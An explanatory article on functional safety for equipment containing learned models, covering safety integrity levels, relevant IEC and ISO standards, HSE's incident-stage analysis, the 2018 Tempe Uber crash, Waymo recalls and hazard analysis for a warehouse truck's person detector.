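# Functional safety of systems that contain AI, from specification to retirement

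## What functional safety covers and where a learned model fits

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety functions and other risk reduction measures working correctly. It matters in chemical plants, railways, machinery, medical devices and road vehicles, where people can be seriously injured or killed if a protective system fails to act when needed. The basic standard is IEC 61508, a seven-part standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems. Many industries use a standard adapted to their own equipment, such as IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Developers have begun to put learned models, mainly neural networks, into such equipment, often because a network can recognise a person in a camera image where an older sensor detects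 only an obstacle. The AI component of a system is the part whose behaviour comes from a learned model.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical reissue of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, the international technical report on AI in functional safety, which takes most of its safety definitions from the older standard IEC 61508. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a machine that could still hurt someone can count as safe if the remaining risk is one that people accept in the circumstances. TR 5469 also lists a second meaning of risk, common in management, which is any effect of uncertainty on an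 organisation's objectives, including good effects, but it uses only the meaning about harm.

### One safety function, from sensor to valve

A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. IEC (2022), a slide set introducing the standard, gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, so that the vessel does not rupture.

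A sensor measures the pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with 2.6 bar and sends a signal, and then the valve opens. The safety-related system is the whole chain that carries out a safety function, from sensor through logic to actuator. If the valve sticks, the system gives no protection, even if the sensor works perfectly.

The hazard analysis determines what the safety function has to do (for example, open this valve at this pressure within this time). The risk assessment determines how dependably the function has to do it, which engineers express as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For the vessel, IEC asks for SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150, meaning that the function may fail on no more than one in 150 demands, or occasions when it has to act.

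IEC 61508 measures the grade in two ways. For a function called on no more than once a year, it uses the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For a function that is called on more often or works continuously, it uses the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Called on rarely: probability of dangerous failure on demand | The same, as a risk reduction factor | Called on often: dangerous failures per hour |
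|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

In another of IEC's examples, an accident would kill one person about every ten years without protection. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years, but the accident remains just as deadly. SIST's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the Slovenian standards body's copy of a draft for the next edition of Part 1, allows no target for a single safety-related system below the strictest figures in the table, 10⁻⁵ on demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The draft describes those values as the limit of what designers can now achieve with relatively complex systems.

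Confusing the two scales is an easy and serious mistake. A detector that misses one demand in 1,000 falls in the SIL 2 band if demands come once in several years. If demands come once an hour, the same detector fails dangerously about 10⁻³ times per hour, which is 100 times the SIL 1 limit. The difference matters for AI components that detect people, because people walk past machines much more often than pressure vessels overfill.

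A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so the function's parts share one allowance for failure. Here the allowance is one failure in 150 demands, or about 0.0067. If the sensor fails on 0.002 of demands, the logic on 0.0005 and the valve on 0.004 (invented figures), and the failures are independent, the chain fails on about 0.0065 of demands and just passes. If the sensor is replaced with a camera pointed at a dial and a neural network that reads the needle, and the network misreads one high-pressure picture in fifty, its failure rate is 0.02. That is three times the allowance for the entire chain, even without counting the valve's failures.

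### Random failures, systematic failures and a wrong answer from a healthy machine

IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance in a physical part, such as a corroded spring or a dead transistor. Engineers describe these failures with a failure rate, and better parts, self-tests and a second channel all help reduce the risk from them. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in design, manufacture, procedure or documents, and it recurs until someone removes that cause. If a programmer types 26 bar where the specification has 2.6, every vessel with that program lacks protection, and a second computer running the same program doesn't help. The IEC also counts wrong or incomplete specifications, human error, electromagnetic interference, and errors in maintenance and modification as systematic causes.

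Designers in the 1970s worried mostly about random failures. Systematic failures became more important as programmable systems spread, and IEC gives this as the reason SILs exist. The SIST text acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot, in general, be quantified, but it lets a manufacturer treat the numerical target as met if it has fulfilled every requirement for that level. Software "to SIL 2" is therefore software that a team has written and checked with the prescribed techniques, without anyone having measured its failure probability.

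Suppose low sun puts a reflection on the dial's glass and the network outputs 1.6 bar when the needle stands at 2.6. The camera works, the processor has made no arithmetic error, and the program has run exactly as intended. If the network's parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed, the same picture will produce the same wrong reading tomorrow, and only a change to the design will prevent it. The misreading is by definition a systematic failure, and it seems right to call it one.

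The usual remedies for systematic failures assume that someone can find the cause, as a reviewer can spot "26" in a listing. According to TR 5469, however, a neural network's parameters are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify, even though ordinary software checks can be applied to the code that executes the network. There is often no adequate specification to compare the output with, either. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on the road, where it is difficult to define all the cases, including a person in a wheelchair.

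Unlike most systematic failures, misreadings are easy to count, because a tester can show the network 10,000 pictures and calculate the fraction it misreads. But the resulting rate of one in fifty describes the network together with a particular mix of pictures. On evenings with low sun, the network could misread nearly every picture. The rate is therefore different in kind from the failure rate of a transistor, although the calculation with the dial put both kinds into the same sum. Repeating the reading doesn't help much either, since the next frame has the same reflection in it. Two independent sensors that each fail on 0.02 of demands fail together on 0.0004 of them, but two copies of one network looking at the same dial in the same light may well fail together nearly every time that either fails.

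The standards deal with this in different ways. For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, places malfunctions of an AI system under an adapted ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. It places functional insufficiencies under an extended ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. A flipped bit in the processor's memory would fall under ISO 26262 and the reflection under ISO 21448. TR 5469 keeps both kinds of problem within functional safety and adds AI-specific measures to the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures.

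The label matters to the safety argument, even though the valve stays shut in both cases and the person standing beside the vessel is in the same danger. A claim that the prescribed techniques have achieved SIL 2 rests on decades of experience with ordinary software, and learned models have no comparable record. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, describes the same gap in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It says the methods for building AI algorithms differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) expect no formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems at this stage. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and regulation, they want assurance to rest on data from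 development and operation.

### Protection comes second

A safety function is not the first thing to reach for. TR 5469 repeats the order of preference that IEC 61508 recognises as good practice:

1. Inherently safe design.
2. Guards and protective devices.
3. Information for users.

The designer of the pressure vessel would first try to remove the hazard by fitting a pump too weak to burst the vessel or by building thicker walls. Nothing then has to work on demand. If that is impossible or too costly, the designer adds the relief valve and its sensor. Warnings and operating instructions address the remaining risk, and they depend on somebody reading them and acting in time. The basic guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) likewise treats functional safety as one method among several and gives primary importance to means such as inherent safety through design.

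TR 5469 addresses only the second step. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help develop safety functions. It provides no method for AI in the first step, such as a program that plans a factory floor to keep people and machines apart, or in the third, such as a chatbot that answers operators' questions about safe use. A team that starts with TR 5469 may also build and carefully justify a camera system where a slower machine would have been enough.

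### The sixteen stages

IEC 61508 organizes the work into a safety lifecycle, a sequence of stages from first concept to decommissioning. The table follows the numbering in *Functional Safety*, a wall chart of the standard from SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden. "E/E/PE" stands for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic.

| No. | Stage | What happens | Where training a model comes in |
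|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept | Engineers study the equipment and its surroundings | |
| 2 | Overall scope definition | They fix the boundaries of the equipment and the analysis | |
| 3 | Hazard and risk analysis | They identify hazardous events and estimate the risks | Shows which dangerous situations the data must cover |
| 4 | Overall safety requirements | They state the safety functions and the integrity each needs | |
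| 5 | Overall safety requirements allocation | They assign the requirements to systems and other measures | |
| 6 | Overall operation and maintenance planning | They plan how to keep the protection working | |
| 7 | Overall safety validation planning | They plan the final checks | |
| 8 | Overall installation and commissioning planning | They plan the work on site | |
| 9 | E/E/PE system safety requirements specification | They write detailed requirements for the electronic system | Sets what the model has to achieve |
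| 10 | E/E/PE safety-related systems: realisation | They design and build hardware and software | **Data preparation and training** |
| 11 | Other risk reduction measures | They specify and build barriers, mechanical relief valves and the like | |
| 12 | Overall installation and commissioning | Installers set the equipment up and check it | |
| 13 | Overall safety validation | Engineers check the whole against the safety requirements | |
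| 14 | Overall operation, maintenance and repair | The site uses and looks after the equipment | |
| 15 | Overall modification and retrofit | Engineers assess and make changes | **Retraining, if any** |
| 16 | Decommissioning or disposal | The owner takes the equipment out of service safely | |

Engineers follow the stages in a looser order than the numbering suggests. They plan operation, validation and installation (stages 6 to 8) while they specify and build the system, so that they don't discover on site that a necessary test is impossible. Verification, documentation and safety management continue through every stage. After a change in stage 15, engineers return to whichever earlier stage it affects.

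Training occupies very little of this list. TR 5469 maps the AI-specific processes of ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the AI system lifecycle, onto IEC 61508, and places both data engineering and knowledge acquisition under software design and development, which is part of stage 10. Stages 3 and 9 influence training but do not include it. For instance, TR 5469 recommends enough varied data for each risk identified in the analysis. Retraining also involves stage 15. People may have to take the model into account in the other twelve stages, but training is not part of that work, and a very good model cannot make up for a badly placed sensor or a hazard that nobody listed. The same applies to systems without AI. In a British study of 34 control-system incidents, more than 60 per cent of the failures were built in before the equipment entered service.

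### What the IET reviewers found missing

Writing about AI and safety tends to focus on stage 10. An IET committee reviewed a functional safety paper and published a short online post listing what it thought the paper left out. The post doesn't name the paper or its authors, and it offers expert opinion without supporting data. But the list is concrete, and almost every item on it concerns something other than training.

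The reviewers first said that somebody has to be responsible for making the activity itself safe, and that the guidance should cover the limits of the system and its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as place, speed, light and traffic. This belongs to stages 1 and 2. They also said the guidance lacked basic hazard analysis at the level of the activity, such as energy trace and barrier analysis. In this method, an analyst traces each source of energy, such as a moving mass or a pressurised gas, to the people it could reach and examines the barriers in between. They named ISO 21448 as good practice here too.

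Another gap was system architecture, which the reviewers regard as the key to reliable, deterministic safety functions. A designer who cannot predict a learned model's behaviour in every case can still surround the model with predictable parts. Designers choose the architecture mainly in stages 5 and 9, well before any model is trained.

The last two complaints concern equipment in use. Autonomous systems have operational weaknesses, particularly around their sensors, so the design has to allow for checking and maintaining them. For example, a network that performed well in tests performs differently behind a dirty lens. For systems that learn, the reviewers wanted monitoring that keeps pace with the learning and covers security and maintainability as well as safety. They suggested a digital shadow, which is a computer model kept up to date with live data from the real system.

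### Which standard covers what, and what is about to change

IEC 61508 covers the whole lifecycle of electronic safety-related systems in any industry. The current second edition dates from 2010, before neural networks were a serious candidate for such work. It lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards, though TR 5469 notes that this entry is under review. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It describes properties, risk factors and methods for AI in safety functions across industries, and classifies applications by usage level and technology class.

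The other two documents are for road vehicles. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on correctly understanding the situation through sensors and processing algorithms, as in emergency intervention systems and automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in safety-related vehicle functions more widely. For example, it covers an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle, so a developer cannot use it alone. Its structure may soon change. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists February proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements.

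The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication of the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. Voting on Part 1 ended on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and IEC gives the same date for Part 2. Neither part had been published by the start of December. The changes to Part 1 include more detailed requirements on people's competence, rules on how independent the checkers must be, and a clarification of scope on AI.

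Under that clarification in the 2025 draft from SIST, the standard applies to algorithms that existing safety standards can handle (class I). It applies to algorithms that need additional methods (class II) only in combination with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft makes no such provision for class III, for which TR 5469 found no known set of methods that reduces risk enough. However, the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class can still have a SIL.

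TS 22440 has the same title as TR 5469 but contains requirements as well as information. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, describes requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. ISO/IEC registered that part as a new project in May 2024. Part 3, which gives examples of application, had reached the committee-draft stage by spring 2026, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April. A committee draft needs at least one more ballot before publication. If the final text of IEC 61508 keeps the draft's wording and appears on time, it may refer manufacturers with a neural network in a safety function to an unfinished specification.

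## At which stage failures enter a system

The British study of 34 incidents comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's regulator for safety at work. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet for people who use, design, make or install control systems, repeats an analysis that HSE first published in 1995. It describes 12 incidents in detail and summarises another 22. According to FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade notice about the booklet, control failures in the 12 incidents led to a fatal crushing, an amputation, a microwave injury, gas releases and an acid spill. In one of them, a drilling rig began to list.

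HSE gave each of the 34 incidents one primary cause and sorted the causes by the stage of work where they arose. In the table, commissioning means setting up and checking installed equipment before it enters service. The counts in the last column are derived from the percentages.

| Stage where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
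| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In a specification failure, the equipment meets its specification, but the specification is wrong or incomplete. Only 12 of the 34 incidents came from design or from changes after commissioning, the two stages in which a team would train or retrain a model.

### How far to trust the percentages

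Chance could have shifted these shares considerably, because they come from only 34 incidents. If the incidents were a random sample of control-system failures, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 29 to 61 per cent for specification and about 7 to 30 per cent for operation and maintenance. Specification was probably the largest source of failures, but the order of the other four stages is uncertain.

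The incidents were not a random sample either. HSE drew them from those that had been reported, and a regulator is more likely to hear about a failure that injured someone than one that a technician noticed and quickly fixed. If sites catch most maintenance errors before anyone gets hurt, the table understates how often such errors happen.

Choosing one primary cause also takes judgement. An article from SOE, a British society for operations engineers, draws on a separate HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents and concludes that such incidents almost always have more than one cause. In one incident it describes, an engineer entered a machine through an interlocked gate, which should have kept the machine stopped, but the interlock had failed and the machine restarted. An analyst might file this under operation and maintenance if nobody had tested the interlock, or under design if a single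 fault could restart the machine with someone inside.

SOE also puts 75 per cent of incidents within the control of the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for safety. The same incidents could fit HSE's finding that most failures were built in before the equipment entered service, because a site that buys a badly specified machine can often still add a guard or refuse delivery.

In the 2003 edition, HSE acknowledged substantial advances in control technology but held that the findings and detailed lessons "remain applicable and valid" because of the kind of mistake involved. HSE presents the case studies as obvious defects that people could have prevented, and FM Link adds that straightforward precautions would have been enough. A buyer who forgets to specify that a machine must stop when its gate opens makes the same mistake whether the machine's controls use relays or a computer.

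That is a good argument for conventional equipment, but none of the 34 incidents involved a learned model, and some defects in learned models are hard to spot. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, which no reviewer would have found by reading a specification.

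### Where a learned model blurs the stages

HSE could separate specification from implementation because one team wrote down what the equipment had to do and another team (or the same team later) built it. Training data is part of both the specification and the implementation of a learned model. The National Academies report treats the data as the real specification of a learned component, and says it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people in wheelchairs because the training images contain none. One analyst could call this a specification failure and another an implementation failure, even if they agreed on the facts. It would therefore be hard to divide a modern sample as HSE did, with 44 per cent of failures assigned to specification and 15 per cent to implementation.

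Other failures enter at stages that look minor in HSE's table. The National Academies describe distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in use. In their example, developers train a medical imaging system on data from a university hospital and then deploy it in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. The model may have passed every test at the first hospital, but the failure enters when someone installs it at the second. Only two of HSE's 34 incidents had their primary cause in installation and commissioning. A failure can also enter during operation, with no change to the equipment, if the mix of patients at the first hospital changes over the years.

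Changes after commissioning may also become a larger source of failures. Many AI applications work in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of object keep appearing even inside the operational design domain. When a new kind of vehicle appears, for example, the developers have to collect data on it, retrain the perception system, and adjust the controls that depend on that system. Each round changes equipment in service, whereas a relief valve on a pressure vessel might go years without a change.

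HSE's emphasis on the early stages still largely applies to systems that contain AI. The National Academies expect learned perception to make errors however well developers train it, and ask designers to plan the rest of the system around those errors. Whether a misread image leads to an injury then depends on decisions designers make before training, such as what the machine does when its confidence is low.

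No later study seems to have sorted failures of AI systems by stage the way HSE did, so there are no newer percentages to compare with those from 1995. The evidence consists of individual cases, and the best documented is a fatal crash in Arizona.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) assembled a second-by-second record from the car's data and published it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

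The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
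| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but the classifier's mistakes are only part of the explanation. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its type, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking.

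Uber's test staff knew that pedestrians jaywalk. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The software requirements still did not include the hazard, which is a specification failure in HSE's scheme.

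The software was also designed to discard an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed, which made the problem worse. Without earlier positions, it could not measure the walking woman's speed, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, whatever label the software gave her.

Better training might have prevented this death by enabling the classifier to recognise the woman early and consistently. The software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, provided it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. But the design would still have failed the next time a person's appearance confused the classifier.

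### The missing second and the disabled brakes

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

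Simple arithmetic suggests that removing the delay alone would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph before impact. Uber limited automatic deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and it had only 1.2. Most of the useful time had already passed during the four seconds in which the label kept changing.

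The factory-built Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These were real technical problems, but Uber's replacement lacked the Volvo system's ability to brake simply to reduce an impact.

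Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which favours Volvo. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Switching off the factory system was a decision about how to combine two suppliers' equipment. A better classifier would have reduced the need for the factory system on that road, but would not have restored it.

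### The person who was supposed to intervene

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. In HSE's terms, this was a change to a system already in use, made about five months before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

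The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and didn't look up until about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

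Uber had cameras facing its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. Supervisors still rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads.

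People are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and research that the NTSB cites finds they get worse as failures become rarer. A better-trained model could therefore have further weakened the protection that the operator's monitoring provides. An operator who hasn't had to intervene for a month has much less reason to watch the road than one who has to intervene every ten minutes.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Under HSE's rule of one primary cause per incident, the Tempe crash would probably count only towards operation and maintenance. The percentages would not reflect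 the missing requirement about jaywalkers, the discarded tracking history or the disabled brakes. Some of the original 34 incidents may have had secondary causes that were left out in the same way, so the 15 per cent for design may understate the share of incidents in which design played a part.

After the crash, Uber changed both the software and its testing procedures. In the company's simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version included many changes, so the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from better design.

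### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Newer cases come from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, which files a report with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when it recalls its software. The report form has a field for the cause of the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on a May 2025 recall over collisions with gates and chains, lists "NR" in that field, and the three later reports discussed below leave it blank. Anyone sorting these defects by stage therefore has to rely on Waymo's descriptions of what went wrong and what it changed. The cases also involve a single company, so they are weak evidence about medical devices or factory machinery.

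#### School buses

The December 2025 recall over school buses is the easiest to trace to a stage. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and moved the car. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

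The defect appeared after a change to a system already in service, but the change exposed an older weakness. The software could prioritize getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus, and Waymo's remedy corrected that priority. The recall report doesn't say whether the prediction method was a learned model. If it was, better training would have made false predictions rarer, but a wrong prediction could still have sent a car past a stop arm.

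Waymo installed the update in all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether it had worked (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, and NHTSA intends to find out whether they have the same cause as the earlier ones. If the cause is different, the August release explains only some of the failures.

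#### Flooded roads

Better training would probably have helped least with floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software in use since March 2022, so a recent change is an unlikely explanation. The defect looks like a failure of specification, in which the required response to possible deep water on faster roads was too weak. A better model might have estimated the depth with more confidence, but the car already had enough information to justify stopping. As a first remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to narrow the conditions in which the cars could operate, and left the software's response unchanged while it worked on a permanent fix.

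#### Construction zones

The recall over freeway construction is a mixed case because training could plausibly have removed part of the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed those events to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both.

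More varied training images might have helped the cars recognize signs and cones, but they would not have changed a priority that sent a car into a construction zone to avoid something else. That priority is a matter of specification or design. Waymo's remedy covered more than recognition. The new software gave construction zones higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made its remote staff better able to assist. By 29 June, all 3,871 affected vehicles capable of driverless operation had the update.

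In November 2026, days after California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, the company issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The first defect is close to the one that the June update was supposed to fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the second as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, and puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. If the cars did stop at first, they had responded to something and then set off again, as they had at the school buses, so better recognition alone may not fix the problem.

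## Analysing hazards and writing the safety requirements

Uber's requirements in Tempe left out people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, a hazard its test staff knew well. Safety engineers try to correct such omissions before anyone builds or trains the system. They describe the activity and the people exposed to it, set the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), look for hazards and estimate the risk of each. Then they decide how much risk is tolerable and assign the resulting requirements to the parts of the system, including the AI component.

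An invented example, with invented figures, is a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse. A camera and a neural network detect people in its path, and a conventional laser scanner provides a second means of stopping. Two people cross the truck's path per operating hour, and one in 100 failures to stop causes a serious injury. The tolerable rate is one serious injury per million operating hours.

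### The people exposed and the limits of use

The analysis starts by identifying who is in the building. Order pickers crouch at the bottom shelves, mechanics lie on the floor to reach a conveyor, and lorry drivers walk in from the loading dock with no training. An analyst who talks only to the day shift may miss the cleaners who come at night.

Hazards are easier to analyse on enclosed sites than on public roads. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) describes parcel and freight depots where automated vehicles share the yard with human-driven service vehicles and workers on foot, at speeds of up to 15 mph. The paper calls this mix of participants predictable. A fence does keep out most unexpected people and vehicles, but a new employee inside it may still act unpredictably.

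A useful ODD consists of measurable limits. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a camera system from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The paper presents each element of the ODD in the same form, with its limits and the assumptions behind them. The limits for human movement include a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so an engineer can calculate that a person walking at that speed covers 0.8 metres during half a second of processing delay. A reviewer can also object that the ODD excludes someone running from a fire, who could still be in front of the machine.

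The truck's operational design domain (ODD) might cover indoor aisles with a dry, level floor and the lights on, a fixed top speed, and adults who stand, walk or crouch. This excludes the yard outside, power cuts and running workers, and each exclusion needs something to enforce it. A barrier at the dock door can keep the truck out of the yard. A rule against running is much weaker, because workers in a hurry are likely to break it.

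### Guidewords for a person detector

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts use a short set of guidewords to ask how the output of each function of a system could deviate from what the designers intended. The table applies most of the guidewords in IET's list to the truck's person detector.

| Guideword | What the detector might do | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reports nobody while a picker is in the path | The truck drives on |
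| Too late | Reports the picker when the truck is already too close | The truck brakes but still hits the picker |
| Too early | Reports someone far away who is leaving the aisle | The truck stops needlessly |
| Too little | Underestimates how far the picker extends into the path | The truck passes too close |
| As well as | Reports the picker and also a coat on a hook | The truck stays stopped after the picker has gone |
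| Part of | Reports only one of two people walking together | The truck sets off when the first has passed |
| Opposite | Places someone on the left who is on the right | The truck steers towards the person |
| Other than | Classifies a crouching picker as a box | The truck steers around the "box" with too little clearance |

Needless stops can also cause harm. A load can slide off when the truck brakes hard, and staff who tire of the truck stopping for coats may find a way to switch the detector off.

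The team opens a hazard record for each deviation that could injure someone. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, the record specifies who or what could be harmed, the triggering conditions, the observable signals and the potential severity. The signals are hard to specify for the "none" row. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring object detectors, points out that when a detector misses an object, the planning software receives no indication that anything is missing. The record therefore has to name another source of warning, such as the laser scanner or, as in *TRIM*, a monitor that follows the network's internal activity over several frames.

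A missed detection is not always hazardous. IET describes how a machine learning failure can lead to a software failure, then a system failure, then a hazard, and how this sequence can stop at any stage. If the network misses a mechanic behind the truck while the truck drives forward, the miss does not endanger the mechanic. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) suggests using the hazard analysis to find when a model's errors become dangerous. The team can then concentrate on those errors.

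Applying guidewords to one component tends to reveal only that component's deviations. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Suppose the truck stops for a crouching picker, and a supervisor whose screen shows an empty aisle presses "resume". The picker is then in danger even though the detector worked. The IET also recommends inviting a data scientist to the analysis, since the other participants may not know how models fail.

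### Conditions that trigger a miss

Every deviation in the table can occur without a broken part. In an analysis of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), engineers look for conditions that could cause these deviations while the camera, computer and program all work as designed. They call these triggering conditions.

Kurzidem and colleagues group the dangerous situations for their detector under occlusion, unusual poses and unexpected appearance. A box can hide most of the person carrying it, a worker may bend down to tie a shoe, and a fire-protection suit can make someone look unlike any person in the training images. They attribute the difficulty with unusual poses to the usual datasets, in which people typically walk or stand upright. Crouching people are rare in street scenes, but pickers crouch all day in a warehouse with shelves at floor level, so an edge case in a general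 dataset is part of normal operation there.

Analysing glare also takes local knowledge. Low sun through an open dock door might wash out part of the picture for twenty minutes on winter mornings, just when the lorries arrive. If the analyst records only "glare", the record will omit that overlap.

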